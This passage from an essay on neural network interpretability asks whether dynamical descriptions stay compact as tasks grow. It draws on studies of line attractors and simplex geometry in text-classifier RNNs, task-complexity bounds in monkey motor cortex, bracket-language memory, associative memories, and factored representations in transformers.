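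To see how a network might handle such phrases, they invented a small language. Its ordinary words have scores from −2 to +2. One extra word acts like "extremely" and doubles the score of the next word, and another acts like "not" and reverses the scores of the next four. A network trained on this language still had a line attractor, but the two modifiers pushed the state off the line instead of along it. Words have a different effect when the state is off the line, so "good" after "not" lowers the total. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and for four steps after "not", matching the rules of the language.

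Because real reviews don't come with a list of modifiers, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo looked for them by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to whatever came next. The words with large effects included "not", "never" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "zero" (as in "zero stars"). Two directions captured 96.2% of the variance in the displacements these words caused. The effects fade quickly, with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. When they removed these two directions from the state at every step, the network stopped handling modifiers but still added up scores.

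This plane did not show up in the two directions that capture the most variance in the network's states, because a brief excursion after an occasional word adds little variance, even if it reverses the meaning of a sentence. Counting the directions needed for 90% of the variance can therefore leave out part of the mechanism, so a low count is weaker evidence of a simple computation than it might seem.

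The network also gives extra weight to the beginnings and ends of reviews. Its initial state lies off the line, in the modifier plane, so the opening words count for more, as if "extremely" came before them. The latest words have a temporary extra effect through two further modes, with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens. Both effects add very little accuracy. The network gave 68 fewer correct answers on the test set without the emphasis on openings, and 20 fewer without the emphasis on endings.

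A full description of a two-way judgement has five dimensions: one for the total, two for modifiers and two for recent words. Each refinement added one or two dimensions or reused existing ones, and none multiplied the number of dimensions.

Modifiers are a better test of combinatorial growth than this count suggests, because they interact with other words. With 400 modifiers and the network's vocabulary of 90,000 words, there are 36 million possible pairs, and in principle each could need its own entry. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that a formula with three components captured 98% of the variation in how modifiers change the network's response to words. It uses three strengths for each modifier and three extra weights for each word, or about 271,000 numbers in total. That is still a long table, but it grows with the number of modifiers plus the number of words, not with their product.

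The researchers also used their explanation to improve a bag-of-words model that had 93.57% accuracy on Yelp. They added 400 modifiers whose effects fade, and gave special treatment to the beginnings and ends of reviews. Accuracy rose to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the best recurrent network, which reached 95.84%. This is strong evidence that the explanation captures most of what makes the network accurate. It is also much better evidence than the linearised network provided, because it shows that the explanation can be used to build a more accurate model.

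The effect of several modifiers close together is less clear. The invented language ruled out a second "not" within four words of the first, and two "extremely"s in a row, to avoid overly complex effects, but real sentences have no such restrictions.

### More categories, more dimensions

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, asked what happens to the line when there are more than two possible answers. They trained recurrent networks on real documents and on invented languages in which certain words count as evidence for certain categories. The near-fixed points formed these shapes:

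| Task | Possible answers | Dimensions | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable or unfavourable | 2 | 1 | Line |
| Three news topics | 3 | 2 | Triangle |
| Four news topics | 4 | 3 | Tetrahedron |
| Ten invented categories | 10 | 9 | Simplex |
| Star rating | 5 | 2 | Plane |
| Two independent labels | 4 | 2 | Square |
| Three independent labels (invented) | 8 | 3 | Cube |

A simplex is the general form of the triangle and the tetrahedron, with one corner for each category. For N mutually exclusive categories, it has N − 1 dimensions. One might expect N, with a running total for each category, but the network's last layer makes one of them redundant. It turns the scores s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>N</sub> into probabilities with the softmax formula

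p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>s<sub>N</sub></sup>)

Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The network therefore only has to track the differences between scores. With three topics, these differences fit in a plane, where a word like "football" moves the state towards the sports corner of a triangle.

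The evidence is better for invented languages than for real text. Aitken and colleagues tested up to ten invented categories, and for each number of categories N, more than 95% of the variance was in N − 1 dimensions. With real documents, they tested at most four categories. One collection, of encyclopedia entries, has 14, but they used subsets of three and four.

Star ratings are an exception to this pattern, because two dimensions accounted for more than 98% of the variance when five exclusive answers would be expected to need four. The two dimensions roughly track whether the review is good or bad and how strongly the reviewer feels. This is why a single "horrible" has a different effect from several uses of "poor". Mild words count as evidence for a middling rating, and "okay" points towards three stars.

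The dimension drops because the categories are related. A review full of four-star words has more in common with a five-star review than with a one-star review, so the five totals don't vary freely. Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from the text alone, by counting how often each word appeared in each category and finding how many independent patterns the counts contained. So for a task of this type, one can estimate how large the description will be before looking inside the network.

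The estimate is not exact, because training settings also matter. Networks are often trained with a penalty on large weights, and strengthening this penalty flattened the tetrahedron for four news topics into a square. Sports ended up opposite business in 26 of 30 networks, and opposite science and technology in the other four. Words that favour sports tend to count against both topics, most strongly against business. For star ratings, stronger penalties reduced the plane to a line and then to a point, and accuracy dropped sharply each time.

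A lower dimension can make the explanation longer. The tetrahedron can be described as "compare the totals for four topics", but describing the square also requires saying which topics are opposite each other and what the network loses by that arrangement. For the star ratings, a lower dimension does simplify the explanation, because two quantities with recognisable meanings replace five totals. But the researchers had to infer those meanings from how individual words moved the state, and "sentiment" and "intensity" are only rough names for them.

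### Independent labels and the corners of a cube

The results for independent labels come closest to addressing combinatorial scaling. Aitken and colleagues trained networks on Reddit comments that people had tagged with emotions. The networks had to decide whether each comment expressed admiration and whether it expressed approval. A comment can express both or neither. The networks kept a running total for each emotion, and their near-fixed points formed a square, with a corner for each of the four combinations. For an invented language with three independent labels, the near-fixed points formed a cube.

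The cube has eight corners, one for each combination of labels. If the combinations were unrelated categories, the network would need a seven-dimensional simplex. It needs only three dimensions because each label has its own direction, which is an example of a factored representation. Aitken and colleagues generalise from these cases to N labels, which should give an N-dimensional hypercube with 2<sup>N</sup> corners.

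Each new label adds one dimension and doubles the number of corners, as each new bit did for the flip-flop. The full set of Reddit comments has 27 emotions. If they were all independent, the rule "keep a running total for each emotion and compare it with a threshold" would cover about 134 million corners. These corners are the extremes of one continuous region in which the state can rest almost anywhere, whereas the flip-flop's attractors are separate memories.

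This is the best support that the text classifiers offer for the hope that dynamical descriptions stay short, but its strength depends on whether the labels are independent. In the invented language, they were independent by design. For admiration and approval, the researchers resampled the comments until all four combinations were equally common, and they found that this balancing was important for getting the clean result. When they added a third emotion, annoyance, without balancing the data, the near-fixed points lay mostly in two dimensions instead of forming a cube. They suspect this was because very few comments carried more than one label.

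That network can be described with two dimensions instead of a cube's three, but it doesn't keep three separate totals, so the description would also have to explain how the three emotions share those two dimensions. With 27 emotions, many of which overlap in real comments, there could be a lot of sharing to describe. Aitken and colleagues tested no more than three labels, so going from the cube to large hypercubes is an extrapolation. It also concerns labels for a single task, and is little evidence about networks that learn many tasks at once.

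### Less tidy data

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) provides a later test of the account. It uses small recurrent networks trained to work out what a user wants from a digital assistant, such as playing music or getting a weather forecast. The first set of requests has seven intents with about 2,000 examples each, so the simplex rule predicts six dimensions.

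In networks with 20 hidden units, the researchers found four or five, depending on the network type, using the same 95% threshold as Aitken and colleagues. The number also changed with the sizes of the layers, so the rule was closer to an upper limit than a prediction.

The search also found a different arrangement of fixed points, with a few separate attractors and saddle points among them instead of a continuous region where the state could rest anywhere. One network had three attractors, three saddles with a single unstable direction and one saddle with more than one. Another had five attractors and 16 saddles. Both did the same task, but the second had three times as many fixed points. Results from the sentiment networks had suggested that different designs would learn much the same mechanism, but these results make that look less general.

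There were also fewer attractors than intents. The final states still formed seven distinct clusters, one for each intent, and the readout for each intent pointed almost directly at its cluster. Counting attractors would therefore give the wrong number of categories the network distinguishes. A request ends after a few words, and only the state at that moment matters, so it doesn't have to be at an attractor.

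The second set of requests comes from customers asking about flights. It is much more unbalanced than the first, with nearly 74% of the examples belonging to a single intent, asking for a flight. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues analysed 16 intents in a network with 64 hidden units. Nine dimensions captured 95% of the variance, fewer than the 15 that the simplex rule would give. Overall accuracy was 93.7%.

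These numbers are low partly because the network fails to separate some intents. The common intents form clear clusters, but most of the rare ones overlap in a single dense region. The network saw six questions about meals in training and got all six in the test wrong. Low dimension can mean that a network represents everything it needs compactly or that it has failed to learn some distinctions, and the number of dimensions isn't enough to determine which.

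The geometry still helps explain what went wrong. Requests for flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the readout pointed in the wrong direction, so the network often missed them. The network did reasonably well on questions about aircraft, although they overlapped with other intents, because the readout pointed at the middle of their region. These explanations are good, but each covers only one intent. As the data gets messier, the short general statement needs more of them to supplement it, and the account starts to become a list again.

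### Tasks that need more than running totals

In all the successful cases, the network reads words, adds up evidence and outputs a result at the end. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be the whole method for language modelling or translation. They think running totals could still be a useful component, with other processing built on top, as the handling of modifiers is built on the line attractor in sentiment networks. That is plausible, but we still don't know how many other components there would be.

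Several members of the same group went on to study translation. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, trained networks in which one part reads a sentence and another writes its translation. They split each hidden state into three pieces:

h(t) = μ(t) + χ(x) + Δh(t)

The first piece, μ(t), is the average state at position t across all words. χ(x) is the average effect of the word x across all positions. Δh(t) is everything else, including the effect of context. If Δh is small, the description is short, with one entry for each position and one for each word.

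On a toy task that replaced each word with its partner in a dictionary, Δh was negligible in the networks with attention. The position piece determined where the network attended, and the word piece gave the translation. Another task used an artificial command language, in which "run twice" becomes "RUN RUN" and "run left" becomes "LTURN RUN". Context matters more in this task, and one network learned to treat "run twice" almost as if it were "run run". Even so, subtracting the position piece removed 90% of the variance in a given word's hidden states in one type of network and 95% in another.

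For translation from English to French, the same subtraction removed only 8% and 25%, even though these were still modest networks working on sentences of at most 15 tokens. The word pieces still lined up with the right French words, but most of the variation in the state was now in the leftover piece, which the method doesn't explain. Another way of dividing up the state might do better. This one doesn't involve fixed points, so its weakness on French doesn't count for or against an attractor account.

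All those figures come from networks with attention. The group also trained recurrent networks without attention, which have to carry the whole sentence in the hidden state. The three-part split gave little insight into these networks, even on the dictionary task, which has a vocabulary of three words.

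## When variables are added, do dimensions multiply or add?

In the text classifiers, each independent label added one dimension and doubled the number of combinations. This pattern would help keep dynamical descriptions short, but it isn't guaranteed. Neuroscientists calculate the largest number of dimensions a population of neurons could use in a given task with a formula that multiplies the contributions of different variables.

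### A ceiling set by the task

The formula's central quantity is neuronal task complexity, which Gao and Ganguli introduced in outline. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) worked out the mathematics in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* and applied it to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching for targets.

A reach towards a single target takes about 600 milliseconds. In one monkey, the pattern of activity across the neurons took about 126 milliseconds to become appreciably different. That leaves time for about 600/126 ≈ 4.8 different patterns, and multiplying this by √(2/π), or about 0.80, gives an upper limit of 3.80 dimensions.

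Reach direction is another variable, and it covers a full circle, or 2π radians. The activity differed appreciably only between directions at least 1.82 radians apart, so the same calculation gives an upper limit of 2.75 dimensions for direction.

The ceiling for both variables together allows for the worst case, in which activity varies with direction along different dimensions at each stage of the reach. Each of the 3.80 dimensions for time then brings its own 2.75 for direction, and the ceiling is their product, about 10.5. For K variables, the formula is

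NTC = C × (L<sub>1</sub>/λ<sub>1</sub>) × (L<sub>2</sub>/λ<sub>2</sub>) × … × (L<sub>K</sub>/λ<sub>K</sub>)

Here C is a constant, L<sub>k</sub> is the range of variable k, and λ<sub>k</sub> is its correlation length, which is how far the variable has to move before the activity changes appreciably. Gao and colleagues proved that the dimension of the activity can't exceed the value of this formula, or the number of recorded neurons if that is smaller.

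They measure dimension with the participation ratio, (Σμ)²/Σμ², where the μ's are the variances along the principal directions of the data. The ratio needn't be a whole number. It is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all of it.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 109 | 42 |
| Ceiling if dimensions multiply | 10.5 | 8.6 |
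| Rough ceiling if they add | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Measured dimension | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The activity of the 109 recorded motor cortex neurons had 7.1 dimensions. Gao and colleagues attribute this low number to the simplicity of the task rather than of the motor cortex, and conclude that the activity is about as complicated as the task and the smoothness of the activity allow. If the other neurons resemble the recorded ones, recording all 500 million or so in the monkey's motor cortex would still give no more than 10.5 dimensions. Consistent with this, discarding two-thirds of monkey H's neurons hardly changed the dimension, while analyzing shorter stretches of the movement lowered it roughly in proportion to their length.

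A network that judges restaurant reviews uses five dimensions, but by the same reasoning, this is weak evidence of how many it would use for a harder task.

The formula gives only an upper limit. A smooth manifold with no other structure reaches it, but Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that stays far below it because its connections amplify activity in a few directions and damp it in all the others. A network that keeps its variables separate can also stay below the limit. If time and direction contributed separately to the activity and their contributions added up, the limit for monkey H would be 3.80 + 2.75 ≈ 6.6 dimensions. The measured values are too close to both limits to show whether dimensions multiply or add.

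The difference between multiplying and adding would grow quickly with more variables. For reaches in three dimensions, which have a second angle, Gao and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 25.4 dimensions, about 2.7 times the ceiling for reaches in a plane. Ten more variables like that angle would multiply the ceiling by about 20,000. If the dimensions added instead, those ten variables would contribute only about 27.

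Not all brain recordings look low-dimensional. Manley, Demas and colleagues report in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* that dimension kept growing as they included more neurons. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns averages over repeated trials in one region of similar neurons. But it is a reason not to treat the low dimensions found in simple tasks as typical of brains.

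### Three counts with 150 values each

Suppose a language model keeps three counts as it writes a document: the characters in the current line, the words in the current paragraph and the paragraphs so far. Suppose also that each count can take 150 values. With K counts of n values each, there are three obvious ways to describe what the model is keeping track of:

| Description | Size | 3 counts | 4 counts | 10 counts |
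|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for each combination | n<sup>K</sup> | 3,375,000 | 506,250,000 | 5.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| One feature for each value of each count | K × n | 450 | 600 | 1,500 |
| One coordinate for each count | K | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The table of combinations can always be used because it assumes nothing about the model. The 450 features are enough only if the counts are separable, meaning that a feature for "this line has 40 characters" works the same way whatever the other two counts are. The three coordinates also require each count to vary smoothly along a curve, so that one number, the position on the curve, can replace 150 features.

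Going from features to coordinates makes the description 150 times shorter, however many counts there are. Going from combinations to features makes it 7,500 times shorter for three counts and about 840,000 times shorter for four, and the factor keeps growing as counts are added. So manifolds greatly shorten the description of each variable, but separability keeps the total length from multiplying as variables are added. A description made of features can use separability just as well as a dynamical one, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of a sum.

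This weakens a common argument for dynamical descriptions, which compares a table of combinations with a few coordinates. That comparison attributes both savings to manifolds. The fair comparison is between 450 features and three curves. The curves are still more compact, but by a factor that doesn't grow as variables are added.

The number of coordinates can also make a description look shorter than it is. Suppose the curve for each count spans six linear directions, as the curve for characters in a line does. Three separate curves would need 18 directions. If the counts were not separable, the model could need up to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. The intrinsic dimension would be 3 in both cases, but in the second the model might treat each of the 3,375,000 combinations of counts differently, and the three coordinates would do little more than number them.

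The saving within a variable also depends on its values having an order. Line lengths are ordered, so activity for 40 characters can resemble activity for 41. But 150 surnames have no such order unless the model arranges them by something like language of origin. For a finite set of stimuli, Gao and colleagues set the task complexity equal to the number of stimuli. With three unordered variables of 150 values each, a dynamical description would need the same 450 entries as a list of features.

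Mixing variables, rather than keeping them separate, may be useful to a network. Jazayeri and Ostojic point out that spreading activity over more dimensions can make it easier to read out what a task requires without interference, although too many dimensions can make it harder to generalise to new situations. If every combination of variables has its own direction, a weighted sum of the activity can produce any response to any combination, whereas with separate variables it can only add up each variable's contribution. Adding contributions is enough for a running total of word scores, but not for a decision that depends on how the variables combine.

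### Counting interactions

Whether to start a new line, for example, depends on both the length of the current line and the length of the next word. The same word may fit on a line that has just begun but not on one that is nearly full, so the description has to cover the two variables together.

K variables have K(K − 1)/2 pairs and 2<sup>K</sup> subsets. Ten variables have 45 pairs and 1,024 subsets, while a hundred have 4,950 pairs and about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> subsets. For the three counts, a full table for each pair would have 22,500 entries, or 67,500 in all. This is much more than 450, but only a fiftieth of the size of the table of all combinations.

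The description's length therefore depends on how many interactions matter and how many variables each involves. If every pair of variables interacts, the number of interactions grows with the square of the number of variables, which is inconvenient but not combinatorial. If each of a hundred variables interacts with at most five others, there are at most 250 pairs. Combinatorial growth returns when large groups of variables interact in ways that don't reduce to interactions within smaller groups.

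*How the brain might work* gives the extreme example of how many neurons a brain would need to represent probabilities. For 100 variables with ten levels each, representing any possible joint distribution would take 10<sup>100</sup> neurons, more than the number of particles in the visible universe. If only a tenth of the pairs interact directly, and there are no larger interactions, about 10<sup>4</sup> neurons are enough for the same 100 variables.

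Larger interactions seem likely in language. The essay describes one kind, in which the context determines whether two other variables interact. For example, whether "sick" is praise may depend on the speaker's age, but only if the conversation isn't about health.

Such an interaction doesn't have to use many dimensions. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, designed networks whose connections are the sum of a random part and a simple structured part. In the simplest case, the structured connection from unit j to unit i is

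P<sub>ij</sub> = m<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>/N

where N is the number of units and m and n are two lists of N numbers. The list n determines which pattern of activity the network picks up, and m determines the direction in which it responds. A connectivity matrix of this form has rank one. With one external input, the average activity stays near a plane, one direction of which comes from m and the other from the input.

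A second pair of lists makes the rank two, which was enough for a task in which a cue determines which of two signals the network should judge. The cue and the two signals interact, but the network doesn't need a direction for every combination of their values. However, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic chose the connections themselves, for tasks with only a few variables. Their result shows that compact solutions to such tasks exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them in a language model.

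Circuit descriptions and dynamical descriptions both have to include the interactions between variables. In a circuit, these appear as connections between features, or as features for particular combinations. In a dynamical description, they appear as terms in the update rule that involve more than one coordinate. The dynamical description can be much shorter if the interaction follows a smooth formula, such as "the line length plus the word length must not exceed 80". If the interaction is a long list of exceptions, neither description has an advantage.

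### Nested brackets

Researchers can count exactly in the case of brackets. In the string "([()", two brackets are still open, "(" followed by "[", so if the next character is a closing bracket, it must be "]". To continue any such string correctly, a network must store all the open brackets and their order.

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies strings with k types of bracket and at most m open at once, as a simplified version of syntax. In "the cup that the guest who the host invited broke was old", each of the three nouns needs a verb, and the verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns. People rarely nest clauses this way more than three deep, which is why the number of open brackets is limited to m.

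With 150 bracket types and a maximum depth of three, there are 150<sup>3</sup> = 3,375,000 ways to have three brackets open, the same as the number of combinations of the three counts. In general, k bracket types and a maximum depth of m give on the order of k<sup>m</sup> states. An older way of building a recurrent network for such a task gives each state its own hidden unit.

Hewitt and colleagues instead give the network m slots, one for each level of nesting. In their LSTM, an opening bracket goes into the first empty slot, and a closing bracket empties the last full one. Only the last full slot affects the output, because it determines which closing bracket can come next. If each slot has one unit for each type of bracket, the network needs m × k units, or 450 in the example. This is the separable description again, with a slot for each variable.

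The slots can be smaller still. Eight binary digits are enough to give each of 150 types its own code. But the network reads a slot by taking a weighted sum, and this can confuse two codes if one has 1s everywhere the other does and more besides. Storing each code along with its opposite, in which 0s and 1s trade places, solves the problem. With a few extra units, the LSTM needs

3m⌈log<sub>2</sub> k⌉ − m

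hidden units, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. That is 69 units for the example. For a vocabulary of 100,000 types and a depth of three, Hewitt and colleagues compare 150 units with the 10<sup>20</sup> that the older construction would require.

No other method can do much better. If each of d units stores p bits, the network has at most 2<sup>dp</sup> states. It has to distinguish k<sup>m</sup> lists of open brackets, so

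2<sup>dp</sup> ≥ k<sup>m</sup>, and therefore d ≥ (m log<sub>2</sub> k)/p

This holds for any update rule. With p fixed, the number of units must grow at least in proportion to m log k, and the LSTM achieves that rate.

The explanation is shorter than the network. "Remember the open brackets in order, and close the latest one first" covers any nesting depth and any number of bracket types. The binary codes use fewer units, but they don't shorten the explanation, because reading the network's state still requires a list of which code stands for which bracket.

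The regularity of brackets makes this possible because it gives recurrent networks a simple rule for updating a list. They can't create such a rule for a language that lacks one. Hewitt and colleagues note that, for an arbitrary finite-state language with a similar number of states, a network of simple threshold units could need on the order of k<sup>m/2</sup> units, which still grows exponentially with depth.

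Training appears to find some of this structure. Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of the predicted sizes with up to 128 types of bracket and depths of three and five. The largest case had 100 hidden units and about 34 billion ways to have five brackets open. After 20 million tokens of training, the error in closing brackets was below 10<sup>−4</sup> for every combination they tried, even on strings longer than those in training. Training could have covered only a tiny fraction of the states, so the network can't have learned each one separately. The test measured behaviour, so it doesn't establish that the trained networks use the same slots as the hand-built one.

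*On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) extends the result to other languages in which a network must remember a limited number of earlier symbols and update them by simple rules. It doesn't identify exactly which languages allow such savings. It is still unknown whether ordinary text allows them beyond its nesting.

### When there are exponentially many attractors

A description of a network in terms of attractors may still have to include many of them. A Hopfield network, the classic associative memory, stores patterns as attractors, so if it starts from a damaged version of a pattern, its state moves towards the original. With N neurons, it can store about 0.14N random patterns, or about 14 for a network of 100 neurons.

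Newer versions, called dense associative memories, can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with N. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (Lucibello and Mézard, 2023) calculates the capacity of one such model for very large networks. For one kind of random pattern, the model can store at least about 2<sup>N/4</sup> patterns and still retrieve them all. For 100 neurons, this formula gives about 34 million patterns.

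The update rule is short:

x(t+1) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> a<sub>μ</sub>(t) ξ<sup>μ</sup>

Here x is the state, ξ<sup>μ</sup> is the μ-th stored pattern, and the weight a<sub>μ</sub> is larger for patterns that resemble the current state. The sum runs over every stored pattern. If the patterns are random, they can't be specified more briefly than by listing them, so the full description grows with the number of attractors even though the rule fits on one line.

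Transformer attention uses the same rule, as *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed. In attention, the stored patterns are vectors computed from the tokens in the text. The exponential number is how many patterns could be stored, but a text of 1,000 tokens supplies only 1,000. A transformer layer also applies the rule once, rather than repeating it until the state settles.

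In some associative memory networks, the attractors do have a short description. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) compares two designs, each with a layer of visible neurons that hold the pattern and a layer of hidden neurons. In an earlier design, only one hidden neuron stays active for each memory, so 60,000 memories require 60,000 hidden neurons. In the new design, any combination of hidden neurons can be active. If the visible neurons greatly outnumber the hidden ones, the hidden neurons hardly affect one another, and all 2<sup>N</sup> combinations of N hidden neurons are stable.

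They trained a network with 50 hidden neurons on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It formed 57,913 distinct attractors, and the images it recalled were recognisable. Each attractor is a combination of the same 50 components, one for each hidden neuron, so researchers can describe the network by giving those components and the rule for adding them instead of listing every attractor. As in the flip-flop, this works because the hidden neurons behave almost like independent switches.

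Networks with random connections have no such convenient set of parts. *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks* (2012) showed that as the connections get stronger, the average number of fixed points jumps from one to a number that grows exponentially with network size. *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* (2025) found that this number grows faster if the two connections between a pair of neurons tend to have opposite signs, and more slowly if they tend to match.

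These fixed points are not necessarily attractors. Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, found that in their model all of them are saddles once the network becomes chaotic. The saddles are concentrated in a small region, where the chaotic motion takes place. That motion can be described with far fewer collective patterns than there are neurons, although the number of patterns still grows in proportion to the size of the network. Counting fixed points would therefore greatly overstate how complicated the network's motion is.

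Random networks can also have exponentially many true attractors. *Dynamics of Random Neural Networks with Bistable Units* (Stern, Sompolinsky and Abbott, 2014) studies units that excite themselves strongly enough to hold either a positive or a negative value. Without connections, N such units are independent and have 2<sup>N</sup> stable states, and one sentence describes them all. Random connections make some of these states unstable. If the self-excitation is strong enough, exponentially many remain stable, but which ones depends on the connections. The network can also wander chaotically for a time that grows exponentially with N before it settles into a stable state.

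Stern and colleagues simulated networks of 400 units, which have about 160,000 connections. When such a network has exponentially many attractors, a list of them can be far longer than a list of its connections.

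## Do trained networks keep their variables separate?

The bracket networks and some of the associative memories show that a network can give each variable its own part of the state. Training might not lead to such a solution, and this is hard to check with ordinary text because nobody knows all the variables that produced it. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, avoided this problem by generating synthetic data from known hidden variables. They could then calculate in advance how many dimensions a transformer would use if it kept the variables separate, and how many if it didn't.

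### Predictive vectors

The data come from small random processes with hidden states. One, called Mess3, has three states and three symbols. In the main experiment, it stays in the same state with probability 0.7 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.2.

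An observer who sees only the symbols can't be certain of the state but can calculate the probability of each state. Before any symbols arrive, the probabilities are one third each. If the first symbol matches state 1, they become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the second does too, they become about 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13. These three numbers are the predictive vector, which contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. Only two can vary freely, because the three have to add up to 1.

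In general, the predictive vector after the tokens x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>ℓ</sub> is

η = η<sub>0</sub> T(x<sub>1</sub>) T(x<sub>2</sub>) … T(x<sub>ℓ</sub>) / c

where η<sub>0</sub> is the starting vector and c is the number that makes the entries add up to 1. Each entry of the matrix T(x) is the probability of moving from one particular state to another and emitting x.

Suppose N processes run side by side, and the n-th has d<sub>n</sub> states. A network could use a joint representation, which keeps a probability for every combination of their states and takes d<sub>1</sub> × d<sub>2</sub> × … × d<sub>N</sub> − 1 dimensions. Or it could use a factored representation, which keeps a separate predictive vector for each process in its own subspace and takes only (d<sub>1</sub> − 1) + (d<sub>2</sub> − 1) + … + (d<sub>N</sub> − 1) dimensions.

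The factored representation can lose information. Suppose two processes each have states A and B, and the evidence shows that both are in the same state but not which one. Each process then has a 50% chance of being in A, the same as with no evidence. Separate vectors are therefore identical in both cases, while a joint representation can record that the states match.

This problem doesn't arise if the processes are conditionally independent, which means that the matrix for every token splits into one matrix per process:

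T(x) = T<sub>1</sub>(x) ⊗ T<sub>2</sub>(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T<sub>N</sub>(x)

The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies the probabilities for the separate processes to get the probability of each combination. Given the token, a network can then update its vector for each process without using the others. Shai and colleagues proved that if the joint probabilities start as such products, they stay products after every token. The factored representation then loses no information, because multiplying the separate probabilities recovers the joint ones.

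In this case the two representations have the same intrinsic dimension, but the joint one has a higher embedding dimension because its states lie on a curved surface that bends through many extra directions.

### Ten dimensions or 242

Shai and colleagues combined three Mess3 processes with two Bloch Walk processes. Each Bloch Walk has four symbols and, like Mess3, needs two free numbers. At each step, the five processes' symbols together determine a single token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence token brings the vocabulary to 433. The tokens are numbered arbitrarily, so nothing about token 347 shows which five symbols it stands for. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers to predict the next token in eight-token sequences.

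A joint representation of the five processes would take 3<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 242 dimensions, and a factored one would take 5 × 2 = 10. The researchers measured the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the residual stream. By that measure, the joint representation would take 135 and the factored one 10.

Before training, the model's activity needed about 100 dimensions. The number fell below 10 early in training, then rose to 11 and stayed there. A linear readout could recover all five predictive vectors accurately. To locate the subspace for each process, the researchers varied that process's symbols while holding the others fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they overlapped only slightly. The vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer already showed this separation. They had about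 12 significant dimensions, two for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four.

The main model's residual stream had 120 dimensions, and the joint representation needs 242, so the model could have used the factored form only because it lacked room. The researchers therefore trained models with up to 480 dimensions, and these also used the factored form.

In another version, the processes formed a chain in which the symbol from one process determined which of several sets of rules the next one followed. The trained model still used 10 dimensions. The processes affect each other only through their symbols, and every token reveals those symbols, so conditional independence still holds. Interaction by itself therefore doesn't make dimensions multiply.

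### Breaking the independence

Shai and colleagues added noise to see what happens when a factored representation is no longer good enough. With probability ε, they replaced a token with a different random one, without marking the replacement.

This links the five processes, because a genuine token carries correct symbols from all of them and a replacement carries no information about any of them. Suppose a token is evidence that the first process is in state A and the second is in state B. If later tokens make state A look unlikely, the earlier token was probably a replacement, so the evidence for state B becomes weaker too. Separate predictive vectors cannot store this connection, so a model that uses them must predict less accurately than it could.

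The experiments covered eight noise levels, from ε = 0 to ε = 0.5. In every case, the model's activity collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, even when this sacrificed accuracy. It then expanded again as training continued, and expanded more when there was more noise. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the final result was close to the one without noise. From 10% upwards, it took more and more dimensions to capture most of the variance. Even with half the tokens replaced, the spread of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

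Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias toward separate parts. They describe the factored solution as an attractor that models reach quickly and leave only under sustained pressure. "Attractor" here refers to how the weights change during training, not to how the state moves as a trained model reads text. If language models have the same bias, they might keep variables mostly separate even when the variables aren't quite independent.

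The same results can support the objection to dynamical accounts. The extra dimensions came back because the model needed them to predict well. Large language models train for a very long time on huge amounts of text, so they may be well past any early factored stage. The runs with little noise don't show much of a preference for factoring either, since the factored representation is almost exactly right in those runs and the model would gain little by expanding.

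The early collapse also has a simpler possible explanation. Ten dimensions provide most of the improvement in prediction, and gradient descent might learn whatever helps most first, whether or not the architecture favours separate parts. The experiment doesn't rule this out. The later expansion shows more clearly that dependent variables require more dimensions, and that the number rises gradually with the strength of the dependence rather than jumping from 10 to 242 after a small departure from independence.

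More dimensions don't necessarily require a much longer explanation. Here, the explanation grows from "five independent processes" to "five independent processes, with one token in five replaced at random". The mathematics is almost as short, since the new update rule is a weighted sum of two factored rules, one that uses the token and one that ignores it. But the researchers could write the extra clause only because they had added the noise themselves. Someone studying a language model would find extra dimensions without knowing what produced them.

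Random replacement is also an unusual kind of dependence, because it links all the processes in the same way. Interactions in language tend to involve particular variables, and the noise experiment doesn't test such interactions.

### Variables that respond to each other

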